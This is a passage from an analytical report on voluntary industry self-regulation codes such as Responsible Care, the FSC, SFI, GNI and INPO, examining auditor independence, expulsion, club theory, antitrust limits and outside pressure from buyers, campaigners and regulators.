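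Research on ISO 14001, which the American association used as a partial model for its certificates, seems more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues cite Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) found no link between certification and lower emissions.

Even the favourable results may not apply to Responsible Care, because plants generally volunteered for ISO 14001, while the chemical association required its members to get certified. Toffel found the largest benefits among early adopters. A plant manager who seeks a certificate before anyone demands it probably already cares about pollution. Certification may bring much smaller benefits when a manager seeks it only to keep the company's membership in a trade association.

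### The Gujarat trial

Auditors may also see a problem and not report it. Auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report could lose them the next contract. The best test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit outside audits to the state regulator. Although these audits were not part of a voluntary code, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do under all three codes.

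In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a trial in which they worked with the regulator to change these incentives. The trial lasted two years and involved 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

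Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, instead of letting plants choose them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams returned to some plants unannounced to repeat the measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (airborne dust and soot), while the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit.

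The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely emissions vary from plant to plant. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the exact middle to a position where about 42 per cent of plants were cleaner and 58 per cent dirtier. The improvement was moderate and came mostly from the worst polluters. Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between companies that joined a code and companies that did not. 3ie reported that the regulator was changing its rules in response.

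### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

The Gujarat trial changed several incentives at once, so its results don't show which one made auditors more honest. This matters for a voluntary code because an association could assign auditors at random fairly cheaply, but would need new money and staff for a central fund and repeat inspections.

A later laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separated the effect of being chosen by a supplier from the effect of being paid by it. Participants played auditors who received imperfect information about the supplier's treatment of its workers and other social practices. They were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the information looked bad, but not when it had only paid them. The lenient auditors didn't think better of the supplier's practices, so they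 seem to have been returning a favour rather than deceiving themselves.

Payment may still matter in practice. *Audit fees via an indirect payment channel and professional skepticism* (2018) studied auditors from the four largest accounting firms and professional analysts in South Korea. It found an association between greater scepticism and a system in which an intermediary collects the fee from the client and passes it on. Professional auditors with years of client relationships may respond to money differently from laboratory participants. On balance, the case for not letting companies choose their auditors is stronger than the case for not having them pay, and it fits Isman's finding that forest managers would pay more for a lenient certifier.

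Italy has tried random selection on a national scale. Its municipalities used to choose the accountants who reviewed their budgets, but a 2011 law replaced this with a random draw from a regional list. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended. These terms ended in different years for historical reasons, so researchers could compare municipalities that already had a randomly drawn auditor with those still waiting for one.

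Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the reform broke many personal ties. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term dropped from 57 per cent to 1 per cent, and the share with the same surname as a local politician from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Municipalities increased their net budget surpluses by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent without cutting spending. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20 per cent, apparently because officials began taxing buildings that had previously escaped it.

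Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and municipalities became more likely to show official signs of financial distress. They think both changes came from more honest accounting. To test this, they used Benford's law, which says that in many sets of genuine figures about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. Invented figures tend not to fit this pattern. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to it, but those in the country as a whole did not.

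These findings are hard to reconcile. They may differ partly because Barone and colleagues' comparison group included self-governing regions, which Vannutelli left out because those regions set their own fiscal rules. Both studies suggest that auditors had been too lenient when local politicians chose them. The evidence is less clear on whether the towns' finances improved or only their bookkeeping, though better bookkeeping alone would not easily explain a large rise in tax revenue.

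Random selection also has the drawback that an honest auditor may not know where to look. Vannutelli found larger benefits from random selection where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors, but also where the new auditors had more expertise. Lack of expertise would be a serious concern for the GNI, which has a small pool of assessors and needs people who understand both surveillance law and a company's internal systems. It is less of a concern for chemical plants, where many firms know how to audit a management system.

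Independence can also be hard to keep. In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

### Acting on the findings

Honest reports changed conduct in Gujarat because they went to a regulator that could punish the plants. The Italian auditors also had state backing, since a national court oversees municipal accounts. A voluntary code needs another source of pressure, such as the threat of losing the FSC label or membership in the chemical association.

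The Gujarat results are therefore better evidence about auditors than about voluntary codes. They give good reason to expect that GNI assessors or FSC certifiers would report more problems if the companies they check did not choose them. The results are weaker evidence that companies would then behave better, because that depends on what the association does with the reports.

Potoski and Prakash concluded from the ISO 14001 results that outside audits might improve compliance even when the findings stay private. In Gujarat too, the regulator was the reader who mattered. Publication matters more when the association receiving a report has reasons to ignore it, such as its dependence on the company's dues.

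### Early checks and later rules

Even if verification improves conduct, a code that adopts it early won't necessarily become stricter later. A certifier could catch every breach of a rule that stays the same for twenty years.

Early checks could plausibly lead to stricter rules. Auditors need specific requirements to check, so a code's drafters have to turn a promise to "protect wildlife" into a list of things an inspector can look for. Published audits also show campaigners where the rules are weak. But auditing makes each new rule more expensive for members, because they can no longer accept it on paper and ignore it. Timber companies would have had less reason to oppose the FSC's intact-forest rule if nobody had checked whether they followed it.

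The three codes give mixed evidence. Both the FSC and the GNI had outside checks from the start, but only the FSC's demands on companies later became much stricter. The FSC's auditors have more specific rules to check and publish more of what they find, so the kind of verification may matter more than its date. The FSC's founders may also simply have wanted a strict code, which would explain both the early audits and the later rules.

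The US chemical association revised its guiding principles in 2008 and its Security Code in 2009, during the second round of certification. According to Li and colleagues, it approved new codes on product safety and process safety in 2012, after that round ended. This timing is consistent with audits encouraging new rules, but the 2010 BP oil spill had also damaged public confidence in industrial safety. The association had also tightened its code several times between 1996 and 2000, when outside checks were not compulsory.

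## Compulsory membership and the power to expel

Companies may call a code mandatory for different reasons. If the law requires it, a company that refuses risks a fine or prosecution. If a trade association makes it a condition of membership, a company that refuses loses the association's services, and if buyers insist on it, the company loses sales. Responsible Care is compulsory for members of the American and Canadian chemical associations, but a company can legally make chemicals without joining either.

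### What holds companies in a code

A US trade association typically offers its members lobbying, legal action, training, market information and group discounts, according to Nash. A tax cut for chemical makers also benefits companies outside the association, which weakens lobbying as a reason to stay. But only members get the discounts and a say in what the association lobbies for.

Making a code compulsory seems to widen its coverage. The American textile manufacturers' association left its environmental code optional, and only about a third of members took part. Those that did tended to supply clothing brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. The forest and paper association required its members to follow its forestry code, the SFI. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, a sympathetic account by Sampson, reports that members' land made up about 14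 per cent of US timberland and produced about 36 per cent of the wood products harvested in 1995. However, the headline of BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) suggests that some members left over the rule, even though the code did not yet include independent certification.

Compulsory membership also lets a majority change the rules for everyone. When the American chemical association's board approved certification in 2002, members who opposed it had to accept it or resign. But the association had made its code compulsory more than a decade earlier, so compulsion alone did not bring in the certification audits.

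The FSC has no such hold over forest owners, who can let their certificates lapse, so it depends on buyers who want its label. By 2001 the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's had agreed to give preference to FSC-certified wood, according to IATP (2001). An owner therefore has little to lose by leaving unless the local sawmill wants certified wood to supply retailers like these.

The GNI has the weakest hold on its members. It offers companies advice, contact with human rights groups and a way to deal with governments jointly, but no label that helps them sell products such as phone contracts. Several telecoms companies have left its assessments, and others can do the same if they find the process tiresome.

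### The case for informal pressure

Scholars disagree about whether a code needs explicit penalties. Rees (1997), in *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry*, treated Responsible Care as the leading example of environmental regulation by an industry association. "Communitarian" reflects the idea that companies can govern one another as members of a community.

King and Lenox doubt that this is enough, but they set out the argument for it in detail. The chemical association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, and an executive with badly run plants might be embarrassed to face competitors who knew about them, even in private. The meetings also helped companies with good methods find those that needed help. Over time, the code could change how managers saw their job. A chemical company's responsibility had traditionally ended at the plant fence, but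 the codes on distribution and product stewardship extended it to what happened to a chemical after the sale.

Some improvements need no enforcement because they save money. If one company shows another how to recover solvent that the second has been letting evaporate, the second has a financial reason to do it.

Canada provides some of the best evidence for this view. Its association set up regional leadership groups in which companies shared information and pressed laggards to improve. By 1999 members had cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent from the 1992 level, while output grew. Moffet and colleagues attribute part of the fall to reporting laws, legal limits and a government-sponsored voluntary programme. But the association's members and outside observers agreed that Responsible Care had helped to get all members to make cuts, not just a few leaders, as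 one would expect if peer pressure worked. However, Canadian members also had to undergo outside verification from 1994, so peer pressure was not the only influence on them.

The Australian legal scholar Neil Gunningham took a mixed position on informal pressure, though scholars sometimes cite him in support of it. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) identified collective-action problems and other weaknesses in Responsible Care. According to its published summary, voluntary compliance by most firms may ultimately depend on forcing the code on the minority that free ride.

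### The case for penalties

King, Lenox and many economists expect embarrassment to fail when compliance is expensive. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) gives examples of groups that policed themselves without a state. In some New England lobster communities, someone cuts the buoys off the traps of people who overfish. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised and retaliated against anyone who broke their commercial code. Shame should work best in close communities like these, yet they still penalised cheating.

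Lenox divides companies by whether they join a code and whether they improve their practices. The "leaders", such as Dow and DuPont, do both, because they have so much at stake in the industry's reputation. "Laggards" join but improve little. "Free riders" stay out and improve little, and in the chemical industry they tended to be small or to make few chemicals. A few "loners" improve without joining, perhaps because they do not want the public to associate them with the laggards. The leaders may put up with laggards for years, because the code would probably collapse if the leaders left. But the more laggards there are, the less a customer can learn about a company from its membership.

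The finding that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care does not settle the dispute. These firms may have wanted to hide, but they also had the most to learn, and the code would have been a great success if they had then improved fastest. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving between 1991 and 1996.

Members did not cut their emissions faster than outsiders, which is the stronger evidence against relying on informal pressure. King and Lenox also cite the 1995 study of 16 companies, which found that the code most influenced those that already had an environmental programme, whereas shaming should have most influenced the worst performers. The results on accidents are more favourable to informal pressure, but companies already had strong reasons of their own to prevent them.

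Informal pressure and penalties can also work together. The nuclear industry's safety body has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Criticism from colleagues is harder to ignore when it may lead to a shutdown.

### A comparison of four codes

If penalties keep out poor performers, codes that expel members should attract cleaner firms than codes that do not. Lenox and Nash tested this in a 2003 article comparing four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary, more polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Unlike the less successful programmes, those that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members.

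Lenox's summary does not name the programmes, but Nash charts the sanctions of four codes in these industries. The SFI and the chemical distributors' code rank highest, with expulsion, followed by Responsible Care, with disclosure to fellow members, and the textile code, with peer pressure. The programme that attracted dirtier firms was therefore probably Responsible Care, and the one that attracted cleaner firms the SFI or the distributors' code.

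The comparison covers only four programmes. If two of them expelled members, and chance alone decided which programme attracted the cleanest firms and which the dirtiest, there would be a one-in-three chance that the cleanest firms joined one that expelled members and the dirtiest joined one that did not. The sample of 4,000 firms makes the estimate for each programme more precise, but it does not add programmes to the comparison.

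The direction of causation is also uncertain. An association whose members are mostly clean can expel the few dirty ones without losing much income, whereas one with many dirty members cannot. The industries also differed in their customers and public image. Lenox described the link with expulsions as speculation.

### Codes as clubs

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski explain voluntary codes with the economic theory of clubs. A club in this sense provides something that many members can enjoy at once but outsiders cannot, such as an uncrowded private swimming pool. In a voluntary code, the benefit is mainly a good reputation with customers, neighbours and officials. In return, members do more than the law requires, which also gives the public cleaner air or healthier forests.

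Although everyone can breathe the cleaner air, only members can use the club's name, which helps to explain why a self-interested company would join. But the club also has to stop members from using the name without doing the work its code requires.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are thinking of joining an association. Membership would bring each $3 million in benefits over one round of audits, and the dues are $0.5 million. Alder has modern plants and could comply with the code for $2 million. Birch has old, leaky plants and would have to spend $4 million.

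If the association never expels anyone, both companies do best by joining and ignoring the code, and each gains $2.5 million. Suppose the association then starts auditing members, and a company that shirks has a 70 per cent chance of expulsion. An expelled company loses the $3 million benefit and another $1 million from bad publicity. The expected cost of expulsion is 70 per cent of $4 million, or $2.8 million, which turns the $2.5 million gain from shirking into an expected loss of $0.3 million.

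| Net gain or loss, in millions of dollars | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Join and comply | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Join and shirk, no risk of expulsion | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Join and shirk, 70 per cent risk of expulsion | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Alder now complies and Birch stays out. The threat of expulsion has changed both how members behave and who joins, but it has to be credible. If the chance of expulsion were below 50 per cent, Alder would still do better by shirking. Between 50 and 62.5 per cent, Alder would comply but Birch would still join and shirk.

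The result also depends on how much outsiders benefit from the code. If the code improves the whole industry's reputation, Alder might gain $1 million without joining, so membership would add only $2 million. Alder would then be $0.5 million worse off complying than staying out, and a strict association would lose Alder as well as Birch.

Responsible Care seems to have had a free-rider problem. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) found that most chemical firms gained financially from the programme, but firms outside it gained more. The FSC's label is closer to a club benefit because a company without a certificate cannot use it.

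Lenox suggests that governments could make membership more valuable by giving members faster permits, preference in public contracts or lower fines. Researchers have reported that Responsible Care members received fewer or more lenient planned inspections. With such benefits, members lose more if they are expelled, but if the association never expels anyone, the benefits also reward shirking. Birch would gain more than Alder from a missed inspection, because an inspector would find more leaks at Birch's plants. Lenox therefore argues that governments should reward members only if the code has effective ways to keep out or remove poor performers.

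### Antitrust law and membership dues

Pitofsky (1998), in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, argued that antitrust law "only rarely" limits genuine self-regulation, though companies often worry that it prevents them from enforcing a code against one another. Pitofsky was then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce antitrust law, but was giving a personal view.

The law forbids some penalties. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of designer women's clothes who had jointly boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. But in 1985 it held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a stationery dealer would be automatically illegal only if the dealer showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something a business needed to compete.

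An association can therefore usually expel a company that can still do business without it. Pitofsky also thought an association could publicly name members that broke its code, since customers would then decide for themselves whether to buy from those members. In either case, the association should follow a fair procedure that lets the company answer the charges.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious of industry rules. In one case, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep competing plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They sent 230 people to the annual meeting to vote against it and won by 394 votes to 390.

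This creates a dilemma for associations. Companies fear expulsion most when they cannot compete without membership, which is also when expulsion is most likely to be illegal. The problem seems small in the chemical industry, since companies outside the association can sell chemicals freely. The Canadian association twice asked the competition authority for an opinion on Responsible Care and received a favourable one both times. Antitrust law better explains why the American association did not fine its members than why it did not expel any.

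Money is probably a larger obstacle, because associations depend on dues. In the example above, expelling Birch would cost the association $0.5 million in each round of audits. Its remaining members would have to pay more or accept fewer services, while Birch's leaks would continue to damage the industry's reputation.

### The record of expulsions

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, overcame this obstacle. It adopted its own code in 1991 and, according to Nash, suspended several companies that missed the July 1992 deadline for their first self-assessment. All of them later met the requirement and rejoined. In 1995 it ended the membership of three companies that refused to comply with a new requirement to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It voted in 1998 to require on-site audits, and nine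 more companies lost their membership for refusing them. It has not published their names.

The distributors' customers and suppliers help to explain this firmness. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the distributors that handled their products, and the manufacturers' contracts let them inspect distributors' sites freely. A distributor with ten suppliers might face ten different audits, so many members wanted a single audit that all their suppliers would accept. A company that left the association to avoid its auditors would still have to satisfy the manufacturers.

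All twelve of these companies lost their membership for refusing a check, not for doing badly in one. By April 2000 the auditors had carried out more than 120 on-site audits and found that three companies needed another. Companies with deficient systems had a year to correct them. Expulsion thus enforced the audits, while the audits and the one-year deadline dealt with poor management.

The American chemical association did something similar after 2002, when it gained the power to expel companies that were not certified in time. It had expelled nobody before then. The Canadian association had asked one member to leave by the late 1990s, and another had left because it disagreed with how the association advertised the programme.

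In forestry, a company can lose its certificate without an association expelling it. Under the SFI, anyone can challenge a logging practice or a company's certification. A challenge leads to a local investigation, and Sampson writes that penalties can include loss of the certificate.

The FSC can also cut ties with an entire company. It did so with the Indonesian paper producer Asia Pulp & Paper in 2007 and with the timber company Danzer in 2013, though it readmitted Danzer the following year. These decisions affect every part of the company that uses the label, so they can harm it far more than losing one forest's certificate would.

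The GNI has not publicly expelled any company. If it did, the expulsion would probably hurt the company mainly through bad publicity, because customers could keep buying its services.

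## Outside pressure from governments, buyers, campaigners and rival codes

Expulsion from a code hurts a company only if somebody outside the code cares. A chemical firm can manage without its association's certificate until a customer asks to see it or a legislator asks why the industry cannot control its members. Such outsiders can also influence whether an industry writes a code and whether the code later becomes stricter.

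### What companies stand to lose

A disaster exposes every company in an industry to public hostility, including those that had no part in it. Bhopal is the clearest case. King and Lenox cite later polls in which the public thought that chemical companies had no self-control, did not listen and took no responsibility for their products. The shared threat makes it easier for companies to agree on a common code, but it does little to show what the code should require, and public attention moves on.

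A credible threat of law puts a company's freedom to choose its own methods at risk. Meidinger (2001), in *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*, observes that certification programmes attract companies partly through their fear of stricter regulation. Suppose a new law would cost a company $10 million and has a 50 per cent chance of passing. A code that cuts the chance to 20 per cent is worth $3 million to the company, so it would spend $2 million to comply. If legislators then lose interest and the chance would be only 10 per cent even without the code, the code can save the company at most $1 million, less than it spends on complying. The company now has reason to oppose adding rules to the code and perhaps to drop some existing ones.

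A buyer's purchasing rule threatens a supplier's sales. It usually names a particular certificate, and it applies to every new order whether or not the public is paying attention. According to Meidinger, many corporate officials told interviewers they had "no real choice" about certification, partly because buyers demanded it. Home Depot's rule on certified wood is the best-known example in the three codes.

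Campaigns that threaten a company's reputation work best on companies the public has heard of. Few shoppers know which firm milled a plank, so forest campaigners targeted the shops that sold the wood, such as the British home improvement chain B&Q.

A rival code threatens the standing of an existing one. If buyers accept only the stricter of two labels, companies with the other label lose sales, and the association behind that label has a reason to tighten its rules. But if buyers accept both, companies can save money by choosing the more lenient one. The rivalry between the FSC and the industry's SFI has had both effects.

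### Campaigns against retailers

In the 1980s environmental groups organised boycotts of tropical timber. Cashore points out in *Sustainable Businesses in the Global Era* that the boycotts encouraged owners to clear their land for other uses and did not distinguish responsible loggers from irresponsible ones. The FSC label solved the second problem by letting campaigners tell retailers what to buy instead.

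B&Q became a target in the early 1990s over its tropical hardwood. When journalists asked where the wood came from, the company did not know. Staff found 25 different environmental claims on products in its stores, and some of the suppliers making those claims could not name the country where the trees had grown. B&Q adopted a preference for FSC wood, and by late 2002 it reported that 80 per cent of its wood products came from FSC-certified sources. The change took about ten years and required the company to replace its supplier base. Alan Knight, who had led its timber purchasing, said B&Q would probably never have started if it had known how much was involved.

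In the United States, Home Depot's chief executive announced a policy on certified wood on 26 August 1999. Lowe's, the second-largest home improvement retailer, made a similar commitment a year later. Auld (2012) describes a cascade of announcements that also included house builders and the retail chain 84 Lumber.

These promises were hard to keep. For about six months Home Depot bought whatever certified wood suppliers offered, but much of it went unsold. The company then asked the suppliers of its most popular products to get certified instead. But 87 per cent of the wood it sold came from the United States, where FSC-certified products made up only about 3 per cent of the supply.

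IKEA's target was for the FSC share of its purchases in each country to at least match the FSC share of the market there, which meant 50 per cent in Sweden and 3 per cent in the United States. It also set four levels of requirements for its suppliers. The second required a written plan for avoiding illegal wood and wood from protected areas, and the fourth required FSC certification. IKEA got all its suppliers to write these plans within three months, which a trade association that needs its members' consent could hardly have done.

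Buyers' demands did not always keep forest companies in the FSC. Lawson and Cashore's *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification* follows JD Irving, a family-owned Canadian company that managed more than 2 million hectares. Irving had been in contact with Home Depot since 1993. It obtained FSC certification for land in New Brunswick in 1998 and in Maine in 2000, partly to answer its critics and partly to stand out from its competitors. It later withdrew its support for the FSC in Canada's Maritime provinces but kept it in the north-eastern United States, where the forests are similar.

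Lawson and Cashore attribute the difference to earlier political disputes. In New Brunswick, opponents of pesticide spraying felt that government and industry had ignored them for decades. Some of Irving's strongest critics joined the talks on the FSC's regional standard, and Irving came to feel excluded. In the north-eastern United States, timber companies and environmental groups were already used to negotiating with each other. Irving stayed in the FSC there but left in New Brunswick, although it had the same large customer in both regions. Campaigners who secure stricter draft rules can still see the company they most want to change leave the scheme.

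### How the industry's label tightened

The SFI's first text was less than a page long and came with three pages of suggested measures that companies could ignore. It did not require public reporting or outside audits. The industry revised it five times between 1998 and 2002. The SFI added firmer requirements and third-party certification, and the trade association handed control to an independent board of 15. Industry held a third of the seats, environmental and conservation groups another third, and academics, loggers, small landowners and others the rest.

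A member of Conservation International, an environmental group that had joined the board, gave the FSC most of the credit for these improvements. The FSC had made certification familiar to retailers, so a label without outside checks looked weak by comparison. Meidinger likewise saw industry programmes moving away from relying on a company's own word, because the public did not trust it. The revisions had begun before Home Depot's announcement, so its purchasing rule cannot explain all of them. But campaigns against retailers were already under way, and no other pressure on the SFI fits the timing as well.

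The SFI deepened, but it also gave companies a way to avoid the FSC. Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006), in *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, used data on individual firms to find out why campaigns had not driven American forest companies into the FSC. They concluded that the companies distrusted the environmental groups and wanted to keep control over their own rules. By 2003 third-party auditors had certified about 95 million acres under the SFI, compared with 17 million under the FSC in the United States and Canada.

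Competition also affected the FSC. Lawson and Cashore note that the FSC made some of its principles more acceptable to industry, while the SFI's new outside audits seem to have won over some leading retailers that had at first supported only the FSC. Home Depot's preference had always allowed for an equivalent label. Once buyers accept an industry label, the industry has less reason to improve it. This may help explain Judge-Lord and colleagues' finding that many of the rules the SFI added between 2008 and 2016 cost companies little. However, their study did not measure pressure from buyers, so the link is only a plausible guess.

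### When private standards ratchet up

Cashore, who worked on several of these studies, describes a dilemma for any label that depends on the market. If its standards are too strict, the companies that adopt it lose business to cheaper competitors, but if the standards are too weak, the label does not solve the problem its founders created it to address.

Cashore's proposed way out relies on the "California effect", a term from the political scientist David Vogel. Companies in strictly regulated places stand to gain if competitors elsewhere face similar rules. Suppose a Swedish sawmill spends $10 per cubic metre of timber to comply with national law and would need to spend $1 more to earn a certificate. A competitor in a country with weak laws spends nothing and would need to spend $11. If buyers insist on the certificate, both mills pay $11 and the Swedish mill's $10 disadvantage disappears.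 This gives the Swedish mill a commercial reason to support the same label as the environmental groups.

Under this strategy, a label starts with rules that well-regulated companies can meet, gains their support, and uses it to extend the rules to companies elsewhere. The strategy depends on active campaigners and international trade, because a mill that sells only to local builders need not worry about Swedish competition or foreign buyers. Companies in rich countries also have an interest in excluding illegal timber. Cashore cites an estimate by the American industry association that lumber prices would rise by 15 per cent if illegal logs disappeared from world markets.

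The first companies to join will mostly be those that already meet the rules, so early evaluations will find little change in the forest. Cashore gives the Canadian boreal forest, Sweden and South Africa as examples. Cashore and colleagues therefore argue that campaigners should judge a rule partly by whether it could start a "race to the top" later, and that scholars should focus more on how public policy helps private standards.

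The argument explains well who joins first, but the later stages have proved harder. The FSC's American rules became stricter, and so did the SFI's. But certified forests remain scarce in the tropics, where the gap between the FSC's rules and ordinary practice is widest, and some companies in the Congo Basin apparently left when the rules on intact forest became expensive to follow. A promise to raise standards gradually may also deter companies that could meet today's rules but fear the ones they would face in ten years.

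Rival codes can make this harder. Overdevest and Zeitlin (2012), in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime*, review the concern that companies with several codes to choose from will pick the weakest, and that consumers will not be able to tell the labels apart. They argue that competition can still lead to improvement if the codes share a broad goal, give companies some freedom in how to reach it, compare the results openly and revise the rules in response. Their main example is a European Union programme against illegal timber, which connects private certification with laws in producing and importing countries.

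Governments can also require certification. The Brazilian state of Acre made FSC certification a condition of practising forestry, according to Meidinger. Such a rule gives companies a far stronger reason to meet the standard than a retailer's preference does, but the code is no longer voluntary there.

### Internet companies in 2006 and 2013

At a congressional hearing in February 2006, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had to publicly defend their conduct in China, and the imprisonment of Shi Tao was a concrete example of the harm at issue. The next day, Representative Christopher Smith introduced the Global Online Freedom Act, which would have restricted where American companies could store users' personal data and required them to tell the State Department which terms they censored. Congress never passed the bill, but in 2006 the companies had to consider that it might.

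The pressure continued while the companies negotiated their code. In November 2007 a House committee called Yahoo's leaders back over inaccurate testimony about Shi Tao's case, and a week later Yahoo settled a lawsuit with the families of Shi and another prisoner. The GNI began in October 2008 with a commitment to independent assessment. The threat of law probably helped bring about that commitment, but the human rights groups in the talks would have wanted outside checks anyway.

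The second shock came in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how the agency collected data from large internet companies. The collection affected far more users than the Chinese cases had, and it involved all three of the GNI's founding companies. Yet the GNI did not gain a public audit of how its members handled secret orders. In 2015 it made a modest gain when it began to require each company to report publicly on its assessment. Snowden's disclosures may have had some influence, given the timing, but the change came out of a wider review after the first assessments.

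The most important difference was probably who made the demands. In 2006 American politicians could threaten companies for cooperating with a foreign government, but in 2013 the orders came from the US government, which kept them secret by law. Congress was unlikely to punish companies for obeying them, and an assessor could not publish, or perhaps even see, the facts the public most wanted to know.

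The disclosures also led many critics to see the companies partly as victims, especially after reports that the agency had tapped the links between data centres. The companies asked a court for permission to publish more about the orders they received, and in January 2014 the government let them report the numbers in broad ranges. They also encrypted more of their traffic. Customers could see some benefit in these measures without a stricter GNI. The disclosures therefore changed how the companies behaved, but mostly outside the code.

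A third possible reason is that the GNI already existed. The companies had no common answer to their critics in 2006, but in 2013 they could point to the GNI, whose first full assessments were nearly complete. This reason seems less important than the secrecy laws, which would have limited even a much stricter assessment.

### Nuclear power as a hard comparison

The American nuclear industry shows how far self-regulation can go under steady pressure. It set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. INPO's inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, regularly visit each plant, rate it and discuss its faults with its managers. At closed meetings, chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

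INPO does not publish its ratings, so its methods resemble the early peer pressure in Responsible Care and the GNI's confidential assessments. But a poor rating can have serious consequences, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. INPO has rarely given its findings to the commission, but an executive who ignores the inspectors knows that INPO can report the plant.

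Having few members also gives each company a larger stake in the others' safety. Suppose an accident costs an industry $6 billion in lost business and new regulation. If the companies share the loss equally, each loses $200 million in an industry of thirty, but only $4 million in an industry of 1,500, which is about as many companies as King and Lenox studied in the chemical industry. Thirty companies can also keep track of one another much more easily.

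*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes such bodies as key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement at American nuclear plants, because federal regulation became much stricter after the same accident and every plant came under both systems. Researchers can compare Responsible Care members with chemical firms that didn't join, but there are no plants outside INPO for a similar comparison.

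Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for the three codes because it had nearly every advantage. Its members were few, their reputations were closely linked, and a regulator with its own inspectors could shut them down. Private peer review appears to have worked there, but that is little reason to expect it to work in an industry with hundreds of firms and no such regulator. The American chemical association had peer review from the mid-1990s, but each company could choose whether to take part and who saw the result.

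### Promises under a regulator's eye

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested more directly how a regulator affects whether a formal commitment to self-regulation led to better compliance or was only symbolic. They studied a sample of American industrial facilities that came under the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had made such a commitment.

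Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance and threats can affect managers differently, so the first two results need not conflict. A manager who expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to fix a leaking valve, while one who signs a promise because an official is threatening a fine may lose interest once the threat passes. Close monitoring of competitors also reassures a company that its rivals cannot save money by cheating.

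Another explanation is that well-run companies, which would keep their promises anyway, tend to volunteer before anyone threatens them. The lack of a threat would then be correlated with keeping promises without causing it. Short and Toffel could not assign threats at random, so their study is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors.

The two studies also differ on the worst performers. In Gujarat, the heaviest polluters made most of the improvement after the regulator began to receive honest reports. In the American sample, facilities with bad records were the least likely to keep promises to police themselves. This fits Short and Toffel's conclusion that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. A company that has often broken the law may improve when a regulator receives accurate reports about it, even if it would not keep a voluntary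 pledge.

These findings suggest that members will take a code written under threat seriously only if monitoring continues. Because the findings concern individual facilities, they do not show that inspections make an industry code's rules stricter.

### Starting a code and sustaining it

If outside pressure caused codes to deepen, they should adopt stricter rules, checks or penalties when pressure rises, and stall when it falls. The record only partly fits this pattern.

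| Pressure | First response | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | A compulsory code in Canada, then one in the United States | Compulsory outside checks from 1994 in Canada and 2004 in the United States |
| Campaigns against timber retailers, 1990s | Purchasing rules that favoured the FSC | Third-party certification and a mixed board for the SFI by 2002 |
| Congressional hearing, 2006 | The GNI, launched in 2008 | First full assessments completed in 2014 |
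| Snowden disclosures, 2013 | More encryption, and some figures on secret orders | No public audit of how companies handle such orders |
| Campaign for intact forests, 2014 | The FSC's 80 per cent rule | Exceptions from 2018, and a vote in 2025 to replace the rule |

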